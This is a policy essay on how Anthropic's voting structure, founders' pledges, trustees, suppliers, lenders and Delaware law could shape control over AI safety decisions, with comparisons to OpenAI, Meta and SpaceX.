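Some people see the separation of money from control as an advantage. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, a financial planner, praising "the separation of two roles we usually conflate: economics and stewardship." A founder who would lose $53 million from a safety delay has less reason to resist it than one who would lose $2.6 billion. The founders' votes also protect them from investors who want faster returns, which was one purpose of the supervoting plan, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026).

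The objection is that nobody else can correct the founders if they use this freedom badly, because public shareholders cannot outvote them. Popular AI acknowledges that the structure protects long-term research but warns that it concentrates authority in a small group. A founder with little money at stake would also lose little from a bad decision.

A smaller stake also weakens a useful incentive. A founder who sells or hedges is less tempted by a profitable release that harms the public, but also less afraid of an accident that would ruin the company. Having less at stake helps most if the main danger is a profitable product that harms outsiders, but the public is better off with founders who have a lot to lose if the main danger is carelessness that would also destroy the company.

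Research on other companies gives the critics some support. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that as insiders' votes outgrew their economic interest, chief executives received more pay and made more acquisitions that hurt shareholders. But dual-class technology companies have done well after listing. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, among technology companies listed since 1980, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that the extra votes caused the success, because founders with the most promising companies may find it easier to demand them.

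Both sets of results concern shareholders' money. They suggest that a controller with a small stake will spend more of other people's money on what the controller personally wants, which could be safety research or an expensive attempt to beat a rival.

The founders' wealth also makes the effect of money hard to predict. A founder with $26 billion can lose $2.6 billion without changing how they live, and may care more about winning, reputation or the mission than about money. A founder who plans to donate the shares may still want a high price to make the donation larger. The founders influence safety mainly through their jobs, not their votes. Dario Amodei makes decisions as chief executive every day, whereas the general vote elects only three of the seven directors.

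### Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also have more votes than their stakes would ordinarily carry. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Zuckerberg controls Meta. The SpaceX figures below date from before it bought xAI, and the Meta figures are from 2025. The Anthropic rows add the founders' Class A votes to the Class F votes, using shares outstanding after the offering.

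| Controller | Share of the equity | Share of the vote | Votes relative to equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | About 42% | About 79% | 1.9 times |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | About 13% | About 61% | 4.7 times |
| Anthropic's founders, all shares kept | 12.6% | 61% | 4.8 times |
| Anthropic's founders, after giving away 80% | 2.5% | 52% | 21 times |
| Anthropic's founders, at the 2% minimum | 0.25% | 50.3% | About 200 times |

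Anthropic's founders start with almost the same gap between votes and equity as Zuckerberg, but the gap will grow far wider if they keep their promises. In 2015 Zuckerberg pledged to give away 99 percent of his Facebook (now Meta) shares. The next year the company proposed issuing non-voting stock so that he could donate shares without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial. Anthropic avoided such a dispute by creating Class F before the public bought shares.

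The powers that the votes carry matter more than the ratio. Musk and Zuckerberg can elect whole boards. Meta has an Oversight Board that rules on content decisions, but it doesn't appoint directors or control AI releases. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Neither SpaceX nor Meta has a separate body with control rights over safety. Musk and Zuckerberg have large fortunes at stake, which gives them a reason to avoid ruinous accidents but no financial reason to avoid harm that is profitable.

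Anthropic's founders have to share control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust limits their power, but if Mowshowitz is right that the founders can overrule it with employees' help, employees' incentives matter too.

### Employees can keep votes after selling their shares

Class E votes are empty by design, because the shares pay nothing. Employees usually own ordinary shares too, which gives them a financial interest in how they vote. But the S-1's opening description of Class E doesn't mention a minimum holding of ordinary shares. If there is none, an employee could sell or donate all their ordinary shares and keep their Class E votes.

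That employee would have less to lose from a lower share price than a colleague who had not sold, but would still want Anthropic to survive because they would depend on it for a salary and future share grants. The timing of a vote could therefore affect its result. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Canelakes. A proposal to weaken the trust and raise the share price would tempt them more before then than after they had sold.

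About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating equity. The company matches donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Suppose an employee donates 10,000 shares and receives the larger match. If the charity keeps all 40,000 shares and the price falls by $10, the employee loses nothing personally, but the charity loses $400,000. An employee who cares about the charity may therefore still care about the share price after giving up their financial interest.

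Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and people often call him a co-founder, but he isn't a member of the Founder LLC. The filing doesn't disclose his stake (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). It also doesn't count him among the co-founders, so he may vote as an ordinary employee through Class E.

### Who votes donated shares?

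Donated shares could eventually form a large voting bloc. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fund and the pledges by its founders and employees together cover roughly 20 percent of the company's shares. Who votes those shares depends on how the donors give them away.

One common way to shed the stake is to give shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor gives up ownership, takes an immediate tax deduction, and then advises the charity on where the money should go. The charity owns the shares and would normally vote them, but it can transfer the voting rights to the donor. Two charities have done this for Dario Amodei, who votes 4.6 million shares held in donor-advised funds.

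Accounts differ on where those shares came from. Lichtenberg writes that Amodei "no longer owns them", which implies he once did. But Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, reports that other people gave them to the funds. Amodei either kept the votes on shares he donated or, if Dina is right, gained votes on shares that others donated. In that case, he could gain more votes as employees give away stock.

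The current block is less than 0.1 percent of Class A, but it could grow. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have promised about $23 billion of stock, or some 240 million shares at the $95 price used in that estimate. If all of it went to funds that gave Amodei their votes, he could vote about 3 percent of Class A in addition to the 3 percent he already owns. The extra votes would matter mainly if the founders deadlocked or Class A voted separately.

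A founder could also give shares to a private foundation and sit on its board. In *Deductio ad Absurdum* (2009), David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, studied large gifts of stock by company chairs and chief executives. He found that their family foundations tended to keep the shares for long periods, which let the executives keep voting them, and that the gifts often came just before the share price fell. Anthropic's founders may use foundations, donor-advised funds or ordinary charities, and the choice could decide whether they keep the votes on 80 percent of their Class A shares, which carry about 17 percent of the class's votes.

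If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund gave its Class N shares to an unaffiliated charity, they would presumably become voting Class A shares. If the fund gave away all its shares and the recipients kept them, charities would own about 10 percent of an enlarged Class A. Their economic interest would match their votes, but they might hesitate to vote against the people who had given them the shares.

### What does "financially disinterested" exclude?

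Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees are independent of its management and investors and "hold no equity in Anthropic". Lichtenberg reports the rule as a ban on holding the company's stock directly. The table shows what such a ban alone would cover.

| Trustee's interest | Covered by a ban on direct holdings? | Possible effect |
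|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | Yes | Gains when the price rises |
| An index fund that includes Anthropic | Probably not | Usually a very small gain |
| Put options on Anthropic | Not clearly | Gains when the price falls |
| Amazon or Google shares | No | Gains from Anthropic's purchases and share price |
| Shares in a rival developer | No | May gain if Anthropic holds back a product |
| Donations to a nonprofit the trustee runs | No | The trustee's employer benefits |

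Index funds are a minor concern. A trustee with $5 million in a fund that has 2 percent of its money in Anthropic would lose $10,000 if Anthropic's share price fell 10 percent. Put options are much more dangerous, because a small purchase can pay out several times its cost, and a trustee could know about a dispute with the company before investors did.

Donations deserve more attention. If Anthropic's staff and founders give away tens of billions of dollars, many nonprofits will depend partly on the company's success. Two of the four trustees, Neil Shah and Richard Fontaine, run nonprofits. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a gift has influenced either of them, but a rule about equity would not cover such a gift.

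Press accounts of the S-1 don't describe any rules on trustees' holdings in funds, derivatives, suppliers or rivals, though the trust agreement filed with it may contain some.

The description also covers only the trustees, not the directors they choose. Companies commonly pay directors partly in shares, so the trust's four directors may have a financial interest that the trustees lack. Daniela Amodei, who owns about 241 million shares, sits on the board committee that trustees must notify before they appoint a colleague. Nasdaq normally requires independent members on such a committee, but KSL explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company".

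A ban on equity may not be enough, because a director can also benefit from a company's decisions through a stake in one of its suppliers. Sam Altman, who sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the business, told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. That December, Wired reported that he had personally invested in Rain AI, a chip startup, and that OpenAI had signed a non-binding agreement in 2019 to buy $51 million of the startup's chips.

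OpenAI's present conflict rules are hard to assess because it does not appear to have published the full text of the stronger conflict-of-interest policy it announced in March 2024. In January 2024, Wired reported that OpenAI had refused to share its conflict rules, despite telling the tax authorities for years that members of the public could see them. The 2025 agreement with California requires most directors of the business to be independent of management, but such directors can still own shares.

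### Published rules on hedging and pledging

Public American companies must describe their hedging policy when they ask shareholders to elect directors, but not in the prospectus for a public offering. Anthropic's first required description should therefore come before its first annual meeting as a listed company. No public account of its S-1 mentions a policy on hedging or pledging by founders and employees. OpenAI has no such duty because it is private, and no published policy on either practice can be found.

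Meta's filings describe a ban on hedging by its employees and directors. Tesla lets Musk borrow against his shares, up to $3.5 billion or 25 percent of the pledged shares' value, whichever is lower. Coverage of SpaceX's voting structure doesn't report a comparable limit.

Anthropic could close the largest gap by counting only unhedged shares towards the founders' 2 percent minimum. Even then, a founder would need to risk only about $530 million to share control of half the general vote. A higher minimum would keep more of the founders' money at stake but let them give less away.

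## What of shareholders, suppliers and lenders whose main interests lie elsewhere?

A supplier that owns billions of dollars of an AI developer's shares may earn more from selling the developer chips or computing power, so it can lose money from a decision that makes the shares more valuable. The suppliers with large stakes in Anthropic have no general vote, so any influence they have is mostly through contracts. Index funds have votes, but they also own shares in Anthropic's suppliers and rivals. Lenders have no votes, but they can sometimes demand early repayment, and a lender may have bought a contract that pays out if the borrower fails.

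### When sales outweigh shares

Suppose a chip supplier holds $10 billion of a developer's stock and makes $3 billion a year in profit from the developer's orders. The developer is considering a one-year safety pause that would halve those orders and cost the supplier $1.5 billion. The table shows how the supplier would do if the pause also changed the developer's share price.

| Effect of the pause on the share price | Result on the shares | Lost profit on sales | Supplier's total |
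|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 20% | +$2 billion | −$1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| Rises 5% | +$0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$1 billion |
| No change | 0 | −$1.5 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Falls 5% | −$0.5 billion | −$1.5 billion | −$2 billion |

The supplier profits from the pause only if it raises the share price by more than 15 percent. If the pause raises the price by 5 percent, perhaps because investors expect fewer accidents, other shareholders gain while the supplier loses $1 billion. An investor who had sold $20 billion of the stock short would lose the same amount, so for this decision the supplier's net economic interest is minus $20 billion.

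When the pause lowers the share price, the supplier and the other shareholders both oppose it. But the supplier loses four times as much as an ordinary investor with the same shares, so it has a stronger reason to act.

### The suppliers that own Anthropic's stock

Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4 percent, both in non-voting Class N shares. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic closed a private sale of Class N shares to seven technology companies: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. They paid $26 billion for a little over 2 percent of the company. Each made a separate commitment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Google spent about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. As Zinner points out, five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or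 computing capacity, directly or through partners.

The next table lists the main suppliers' shareholdings alongside their business with Anthropic. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft commitments come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the Broadcom total comes from *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). AMD (2026) announced its chip deal in July.

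| Supplier | Known shareholding | What Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent | Has competing AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion of computing by April 2036 | Yes |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Size not disclosed | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Yes |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | No |
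| AMD | $2.5 billion at purchase | Chips using up to 2 gigawatts of power | No |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029, with a right to cancel | Yes, through xAI |

Amazon's interest in Anthropic is mainly that of an investor. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of company filings, values Amazon's holding of Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's orders from Amazon come to roughly $11 billion a year, about 1.5 percent of Amazon's revenue. Even if every dollar of those orders were profit, losing half of them for a year would cost Amazon at most about $5.5 billion, the same as a 2.3 percent fall in the value of its holding.

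Broadcom is much closer to the supplier in the example. One of its leases to Anthropic is worth $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is 39 percent of Broadcom's revenue. If a pause halved future business on that scale, Broadcom would lose $12.5 billion of sales a year. At any profit margin above 8 percent, one year's lost profit would exceed the $1 billion it paid for its shares.

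Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, so they might gain as well as lose from a pause. A pause might reduce the value of Google's shares and its cloud sales, but some of Anthropic's customers might switch to Gemini, Google's own model. Outsiders can't work out the net effect. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named each other in only four. The parts of Anthropic's prospectus that list its main shareholders and related parties cover voting securities, so they leave out the largest suppliers' stakes.

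### What can a supplier do without a vote?

Several suppliers have promised Anthropic more money if it keeps growing. Google will provide up to $10 billion through 2030, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic must also meet conditions in its contracts with certain other computing suppliers, so trouble with one supplier could delay money from another. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. AMD will invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and installs its chips.

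A long safety pause could make Anthropic miss these targets, and Google could then withhold money without taking a position on the pause. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and capacity milestones in the contracts it filed, so it is unclear how long such a pause would have to last. The three promises currently total $27.5 billion, much less than the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the offering and private sale, so Anthropic could survive losing them.

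Fixed bills are a larger constraint. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity, and can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. These suppliers would therefore lose less from a short pause than the example suggests, and would have less reason to oppose it. But Anthropic would lose more, because it would still owe these payments while its sales fell. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after 30 September 2026.

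Broadcom has further rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a contractual "Breach Period". According to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL, certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and limit Anthropic's use of the notes, so Anthropic could lose this financing when it most needed it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest".

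SpaceX probably has the most direct power over Anthropic, although it has no reported stake. The computing capacity it supplies will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once fully delivered. After minimum periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculate that SpaceX could withdraw the first part by early April and the rest by the end of May, before Anthropic's longer-term capacity is ready. Musk could therefore deprive one of xAI's competitors of a lot of computing power. But cancelling would be expensive for SpaceX, because the contract's yearly value equals 63 percent of its revenue.

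Amazon, Google and Microsoft also help to sell Anthropic's models through their online marketplaces, which brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The three companies could raise their fees or promote their own models instead. A cloud company could also use this position to support safety, by refusing to offer a model it thinks is dangerous.

Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. No public evidence shows a supplier using them to weaken a safety commitment. Such evidence would be hard to find, though, because a supplier may not need to make a threat. Anthropic's managers know the consequences of a missed payment and could decide against a pause before anyone outside the company knew they were considering one.

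### OpenAI and its suppliers

One of OpenAI's supply deals gives the developer a stake in its supplier. AMD (2025) disclosed a warrant, dated 5 October 2025, that lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. If a safety pause reduced its need for chips, OpenAI would therefore get some of the shares later or not at all.

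OpenAI can't easily hedge this interest, because the legend on AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025) forbids hedging or pledging the warrant without a securities registration or a legal exemption. OpenAI could reduce the conflict by selling AMD shares after it receives them, but by then it would already have placed the orders.

Other suppliers have invested in OpenAI. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems, but later replaced this with a smaller investment. Microsoft owned about 27 percent of the business after the restructuring, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Unlike the suppliers' shares in Anthropic, Microsoft's shares count in a vote to remove OpenAI directors. Microsoft could use them to support a board that buys more computing power, but the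 OpenAI Foundation would still choose any replacements.

### Why Hu and Hamermesh think misaligned voting is spreading

Hu and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, explain why large asset managers increasingly have reasons to vote in ways that would lower a company's share value. These reasons are a side effect of a manager's size and of index funds, which buy shares in every company in an index. Such a manager may own stock in two companies and vote on a contract between them.

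Hu and Hamermesh say that an institution's internal decisions, as well as its holdings, affect how it votes. They call these internal influences "organizational voting dynamics". One example is a fund that votes for environmental or social goals at the expense of share value.

Managers also bear very little of their savers' losses. Suppose an index fund owns $10 billion of Anthropic shares and its manager charges 0.03 percent a year. If the shares fall by 10 percent, the savers lose $1 billion, but the manager loses only $300,000 a year in fees. A business relationship worth more than that could easily influence how the manager votes.

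R Street Institute's *Mutual fund advisers’ ‘empty voting’ raises new governance issues* describes two such relationships. A fund manager may support a company's executives in order to keep running the company's staff retirement plan, or support causes that public pension funds favour in order to win their business. The paper's main example of the first is an allegation that several large managers refused to back a hedge fund's board candidates for this reason. The incentive is real, but the allegation is thin evidence of how often managers act on it.

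The spread of these conflicts creates a problem for Delaware courts, which give weight to a vote by "disinterested" shareholders when they review some deals involving a conflict of interest. Hu and Hamermesh warn that the largest asset managers could often fail to qualify as disinterested, which would shift power to individual investors and activist funds. Courts also rarely have enough information to decide who qualifies. Hu and Hamermesh propose that courts presume an institution is disinterested, but allow a challenge based on public information about its holdings if its vote could affect the outcome.

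At Anthropic, such a case might arise over a deal that benefited the founders or a supplier. A fund that owned shares in Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Broadcom would have interests on several sides of the deal, and a judge would struggle to work out its net interest.

### Could broad owners want less racing?

An investor that owns many companies may have good reason to oppose a risky race between AI developers. Suppose a developer can take $15 billion of value from a rival by spending an extra $10 billion and skipping some safety tests. The developer gains $5 billion, so shareholders who own only that company should want it to go ahead. But a fund that owns 5 percent of both companies gains $250 million on one and loses $750 million on the other, so it would prefer both to slow down.

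Shareholders who own stakes across the market also bear some of the damage an accident does to other businesses. Suppose a release has an expected value of $10 billion to the developer's shareholders, after counting their own possible losses, but carries a 1 percent risk of a serious accident. A fund that owns 5 percent of the developer expects to gain $500 million. If it also owns 5 percent of every other listed company, it should oppose the release if an accident would cost those companies more than $1 trillion.

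The legal scholar Madison Condon argued similarly in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that a large diversified fund could gain if oil companies cut emissions at the expense of their own profits. Hu and Hamermesh measure alignment by share value at the company where the vote is held, so they would count a fund's vote for such cuts as misaligned even if it made the fund's savers and the public better off.

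Research on airlines suggests that common ownership can affect competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that ticket prices were about 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors owned competing airlines. Other economists dispute the result, and it isn't clear how these owners would have influenced prices. Less competition among AI developers could give them more time for testing, but it could also raise prices and concentrate power.

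I think the case for relying on broad owners is weak for now. Such owners count only harm that lowers the value of companies they own, and an accident could kill people or damage public institutions without costing listed companies $1 trillion. Many also own a lot of Nvidia and Broadcom stock, which would probably fall if AI developers bought fewer chips. Even a fund that wanted AI developers to move more slowly would have little power over Anthropic while its founders controlled the general vote.

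### Lenders who gain from a default

A lender has control rights too. It can declare a default when the borrower breaks the loan contract, demand early repayment, and vote on any plan to reduce the debt. Hu and Black call a lender an "empty creditor" if it keeps these rights after insuring itself against a default, usually by paying a regular fee for credit default swaps.

Suppose a struggling company owes a lender $100 million. The lender would recover $80 million by agreeing to reduce the debt, or $50 million if the company went bankrupt. Without swaps, it should accept the deal. But if it had swaps covering $150 million of debt, they would pay $75 million in a bankruptcy. The lender would then receive $125 million before fees, so it should refuse.

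The lender can prefer bankruptcy even if it has insured only part of its loan. The amount of cover at which it becomes indifferent is:

Break-even cover = (recovery in a deal − recovery in bankruptcy) / loss per insured dollar

Here that is ($80 million − $50 million) / 0.5, or $60 million. The sum assumes that a voluntary deal doesn't trigger the swaps.

Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke modelled this problem in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (2011). They found that some insurance is useful because a borrower that can afford to pay may threaten to default to get its debt reduced, and an insured lender can refuse. Borrowers then pay more reliably, and lenders will lend them more. But lenders tend to buy too much insurance because it strengthens their position in negotiations, and some companies go bankrupt when a deal would have left the two sides with more in total.

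The American telecommunications company Windstream is the best-known suspected case. In 2015 it moved much of its network into a separate company and rented it back. Two years later the hedge fund Aurelius, which owned more than a quarter of one series of Windstream's bonds, declared that the arrangement breached the bond contract, although Windstream had not missed a payment. In February 2019 a federal judge in New York ruled for Aurelius and awarded it about $310 million. Other lenders could then demand repayment, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later.

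Many traders believed that Aurelius had bought swaps that would pay out if Windstream defaulted, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. The court had to decide only whether Windstream had broken its contract. The case shows that a lender can use an old breach to bring down a company that is still paying its debts, but it is weaker evidence that swaps were Aurelius's reason for doing so.

### The market in AI debt

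Lenders have lent large sums for AI chips and data centres since 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that finances computing capacity for Anthropic. About $34.5 billion of it pays for chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Google covers some of the lenders' losses on these if the tenant stops paying.

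Broadcom supports $30 billion of the chip debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and then covers any remaining shortfall up to a reported $29 billion. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5 percent. The supported lenders also get repaid first, so the difference in rates reflects both protections. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), published in October, describes another financing for Anthropic in which Broadcom again protects the lenders with the first claim.

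This support works much like a credit default swap built into the loan. The protected lenders keep their rights but bear little of the loss from a default, so the arrangement makes them partly empty creditors. They wouldn't profit from a default unless they also bought swaps. Broadcom would have to pay if there were a default, which gives it another reason to want Anthropic to keep earning money.

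Investors can also buy swaps on some of the companies that build data centres. Barclays counted about $5 billion of trading in Oracle swaps in seven weeks of autumn 2025, compared with little more than $200 million in the same weeks of 2024. *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Oracle borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026 to build capacity for customers who had signed contracts worth $638 billion. Some buyers of its swaps own Oracle's debt and want protection, while others are betting against the AI boom. Trading volume doesn't show how many buyers are empty creditors.

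Smaller companies look more fragile. Patience, a technology analyst, reported in November 2026 that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, yielded around 15 percent, so investors evidently saw a serious risk of default.

### Could a hedged lender force a choice between default and safety?

A hedged lender could press a developer to break a safety commitment if keeping it left the developer unable to pay. Suppose a developer delays a model for safety reasons, its revenue falls and it misses a rent payment. The lender could offer more time on condition that the developer releases the model. Swaps would make the lender's threat to refuse more believable, because the lender would lose less from a default.

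A lender with enough swaps to profit from a default would have no reason to make that offer, because it would want the default whether or not the developer gave up its safety commitment. The lender most likely to bargain for a release is therefore one that is unhedged or only partly hedged and still wants its money back.

Anthropic could probably resist such a threat at present. It expected to keep $117 billion from its share sales, which would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from September 2026 even without revenue, though it also has salaries and other costs to pay. Windstream had no comparable reserve. Anthropic's position could change if it spends the money on expansion and then loses customers, since its commitments total roughly $900 billion over many years.

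The structure of the debt also makes an attack harder. Many lenders lent to the companies that own the chips and buildings Anthropic leases, so their power over Anthropic depends mainly on those leases. Credit default swaps on Oracle or CoreWeave wouldn't pay out if Anthropic defaulted, so a lender would probably need a private contract to profit from that default. Bond contracts also usually require holders of at least 25 percent of a series to act together to demand early repayment.

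An empty creditor could more easily attack a weaker data-centre company. If that company failed, a developer might lose computing capacity, although a bankruptcy court could keep the data centre running. The loss would slow the developer's work, which might reduce some risks, but it could also push the developer to earn more from its existing models.

Safety control rights offer limited protection against this kind of pressure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace four of Anthropic's directors with people more willing to pause, but Anthropic would still owe the same rent.

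## What does the law do about decoupled votes, and which safeguards would add protection?

Delaware law does not stop a shareholder from voting hedged shares, although a court might refuse to count the votes if they decided the result. Federal rules would require a shareholder to disclose a hedged stake above 5 percent of Anthropic's Class A if the shareholder wanted to influence control, but a smaller stake, or one held without that aim, could go undisclosed. Both bodies of law do less about founders and trustees who shed their economic stake or acquire a conflicting one, so new safeguards would help most in those cases.

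### When does vote buying become illegal?

Delaware's courts have no specific rule for hedged votes, so a judge would probably start from the older rule on vote buying. Courts simply threw out votes that somebody had paid for until the Court of Chancery changed that approach in *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982).

In 1980 Texas International Airlines wanted to merge into a new holding company. Its largest shareholder, Jet Capital, held 35 percent of the stock and could block the merger in a separate class vote. Jet Capital agreed that the merger was good for the airline, but it also owned warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), and the merger would have cost it about $800,000 in tax on them. The airline lent Jet Capital $3.3 million on favorable terms so that it could use the warrants early and avoid the tax. Jet Capital then dropped its opposition, and another shareholder sued.

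The court agreed that this was vote buying, meaning a deal in which a shareholder votes as somebody else directs in return for a personal benefit. But it held that such a deal is automatically illegal only if its purpose is to defraud or disenfranchise the other shareholders. Any other deal is "voidable", so a judge can examine whether it was fair. The vote-buying challenge to the loan failed because three directors with no ties to Jet Capital had negotiated it, and most of the other shareholders had approved it after full disclosure.

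Later judges disagreed about how much a challenger has to prove. *Empty Voting*, a 2007 article by Lee, compares two of their decisions. In a 1999 case about IXC Communications, a buyer had paid a large shareholder of the target to support a merger. The judge let the vote go ahead because the other shareholders still had enough votes to defeat the merger. In the 2002 lawsuit over Hewlett-Packard's purchase of Compaq, which Hewlett-Packard won at trial, the judge wrote that shareholders may sell their votes to the highest bidder, but that managers who buy votes with company money must show that they have not harmed the voting process.

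The Delaware Supreme Court's *Crown EMAK Partners, LLC v. Kurz* (2010) concerned a fight for control of EMAK, a marketing company. A group that included Donald Kurz, a director, had the support of about 48.4 percent of the common shares and needed another 116,325 votes by Monday. Over the weekend Kurz paid a former employee, Peter Boutros, $225,000 for 150,000 restricted shares, or $1.50 a share when the stock traded at about 95 cents. Boutros could not yet hand over legal title, so he gave Kurz a permanent right to vote the shares.

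The court held that this was not improper vote buying, because Kurz had taken on all the economic risk along with the votes. But Boutros had promised EMAK not to transfer the shares before March 2011, and the court decided that selling the whole economic interest together with the votes was a transfer. Without those votes, Kurz's group did not have enough to win.

### Does the rule reach hedged shares?

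The reasoning in *Crown EMAK* suggests that a court could rule against a hedged voter. Kurz's purchase was acceptable because he took on the economic risk along with the votes, and a hedge separates the two. According to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, the lower court had said that the concept of vote buying was broad enough to cover decoupling. The Supreme Court also quoted Hu and Black's definitions, so it knew about empty voting.

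A technical objection to applying the vote-buying rule to hedged investors is that they usually own the shares already and pay somebody else to take the risk, whereas a vote buyer pays a shareholder for the vote. Lee thinks this difference should not matter, because otherwise anybody could avoid the rule by buying shares and then selling the economic interest in them. This is the better view, but in none of the Delaware decisions discussed here did the court cancel votes because their owner had hedged.

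Even if the rule applies, a challenger would have to show that the votes changed the result. At Anthropic, a challenger could normally show this only in a founder deadlock or a separate Class A vote. The rule is also hard to apply if several hedged funds reach the same decision independently, because there is no agreement to challenge.

Under Delaware law, a shareholder's contract to vote with management is also generally valid if the company announces it publicly, according to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Defines Illegal Vote Buying*. A fund blocking a Class A vote could therefore hope that Anthropic would pay it to stop, as Texas International paid Jet Capital. This gives the fund a second way to profit, besides betting on the share price.

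### What a later record date can and cannot fix

*Crown EMAK* describes Delaware's separate record dates for notice and voting as evidence of a public policy against decoupling. Setting the record date for voting on the day of the meeting prevents people from voting shares they have already sold.

A late voting date does little to stop somebody who borrows shares to get votes, because they can borrow for the day of the meeting as easily as for an earlier one. It may even help an attacker. Under the usual system, a hedge fund that hears of a dispute among Anthropic's founders after the record date is too late to get votes. If the voting date were the day of the meeting, the fund could still get them. It could also wait until after the meeting to disclose a large block, because federal law allows several days for the report.

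The Delaware Code lets the board use one record date for both notice and voting or set a later date for voting, but the board must decide when it sets the notice date. An Anthropic board could sensibly use a single early date while the founders' deadlock rule exists, even though a later voting date would suit most companies better.

### The limits of class votes

Delaware's separate class vote gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over charter amendments that would harm the special rights of its Class T share. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter restricts amendments in two other ways. An amendment that needs a shareholder vote must start with a board resolution, so investors cannot put one to a vote while the board opposes it. And if the charter requires a supermajority for an action, only the same supermajority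 can remove that requirement.

The class vote covers fewer charter changes than it seems to. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Decision Emphasizing Stability of Corporate Law* (2024) describes how shareholders of Fox and Snap sought a class vote on amendments that protected company officers from paying damages. They lost because the right to sue officers was not specific to their class. By the same reasoning, a change to Anthropic's stated public benefit might not trigger a separate Class T vote, because that purpose belongs to the whole company. Since 2020 Delaware has also let a company give up public benefit status by an ordinary charter amendment. The trust's main protection against either change is that the board would have to propose it, and the trust's own directors are a majority of the board.

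Mergers are another gap. Delaware courts have held since 1989 that a class vote on charter amendments does not automatically cover a merger that has the same effect. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court enforced a class vote on a merger by Avatex, a drug distributor, because the company's charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Drafters could easily add the same words to any safety body's rights. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires the Foundation's approval for mergers.

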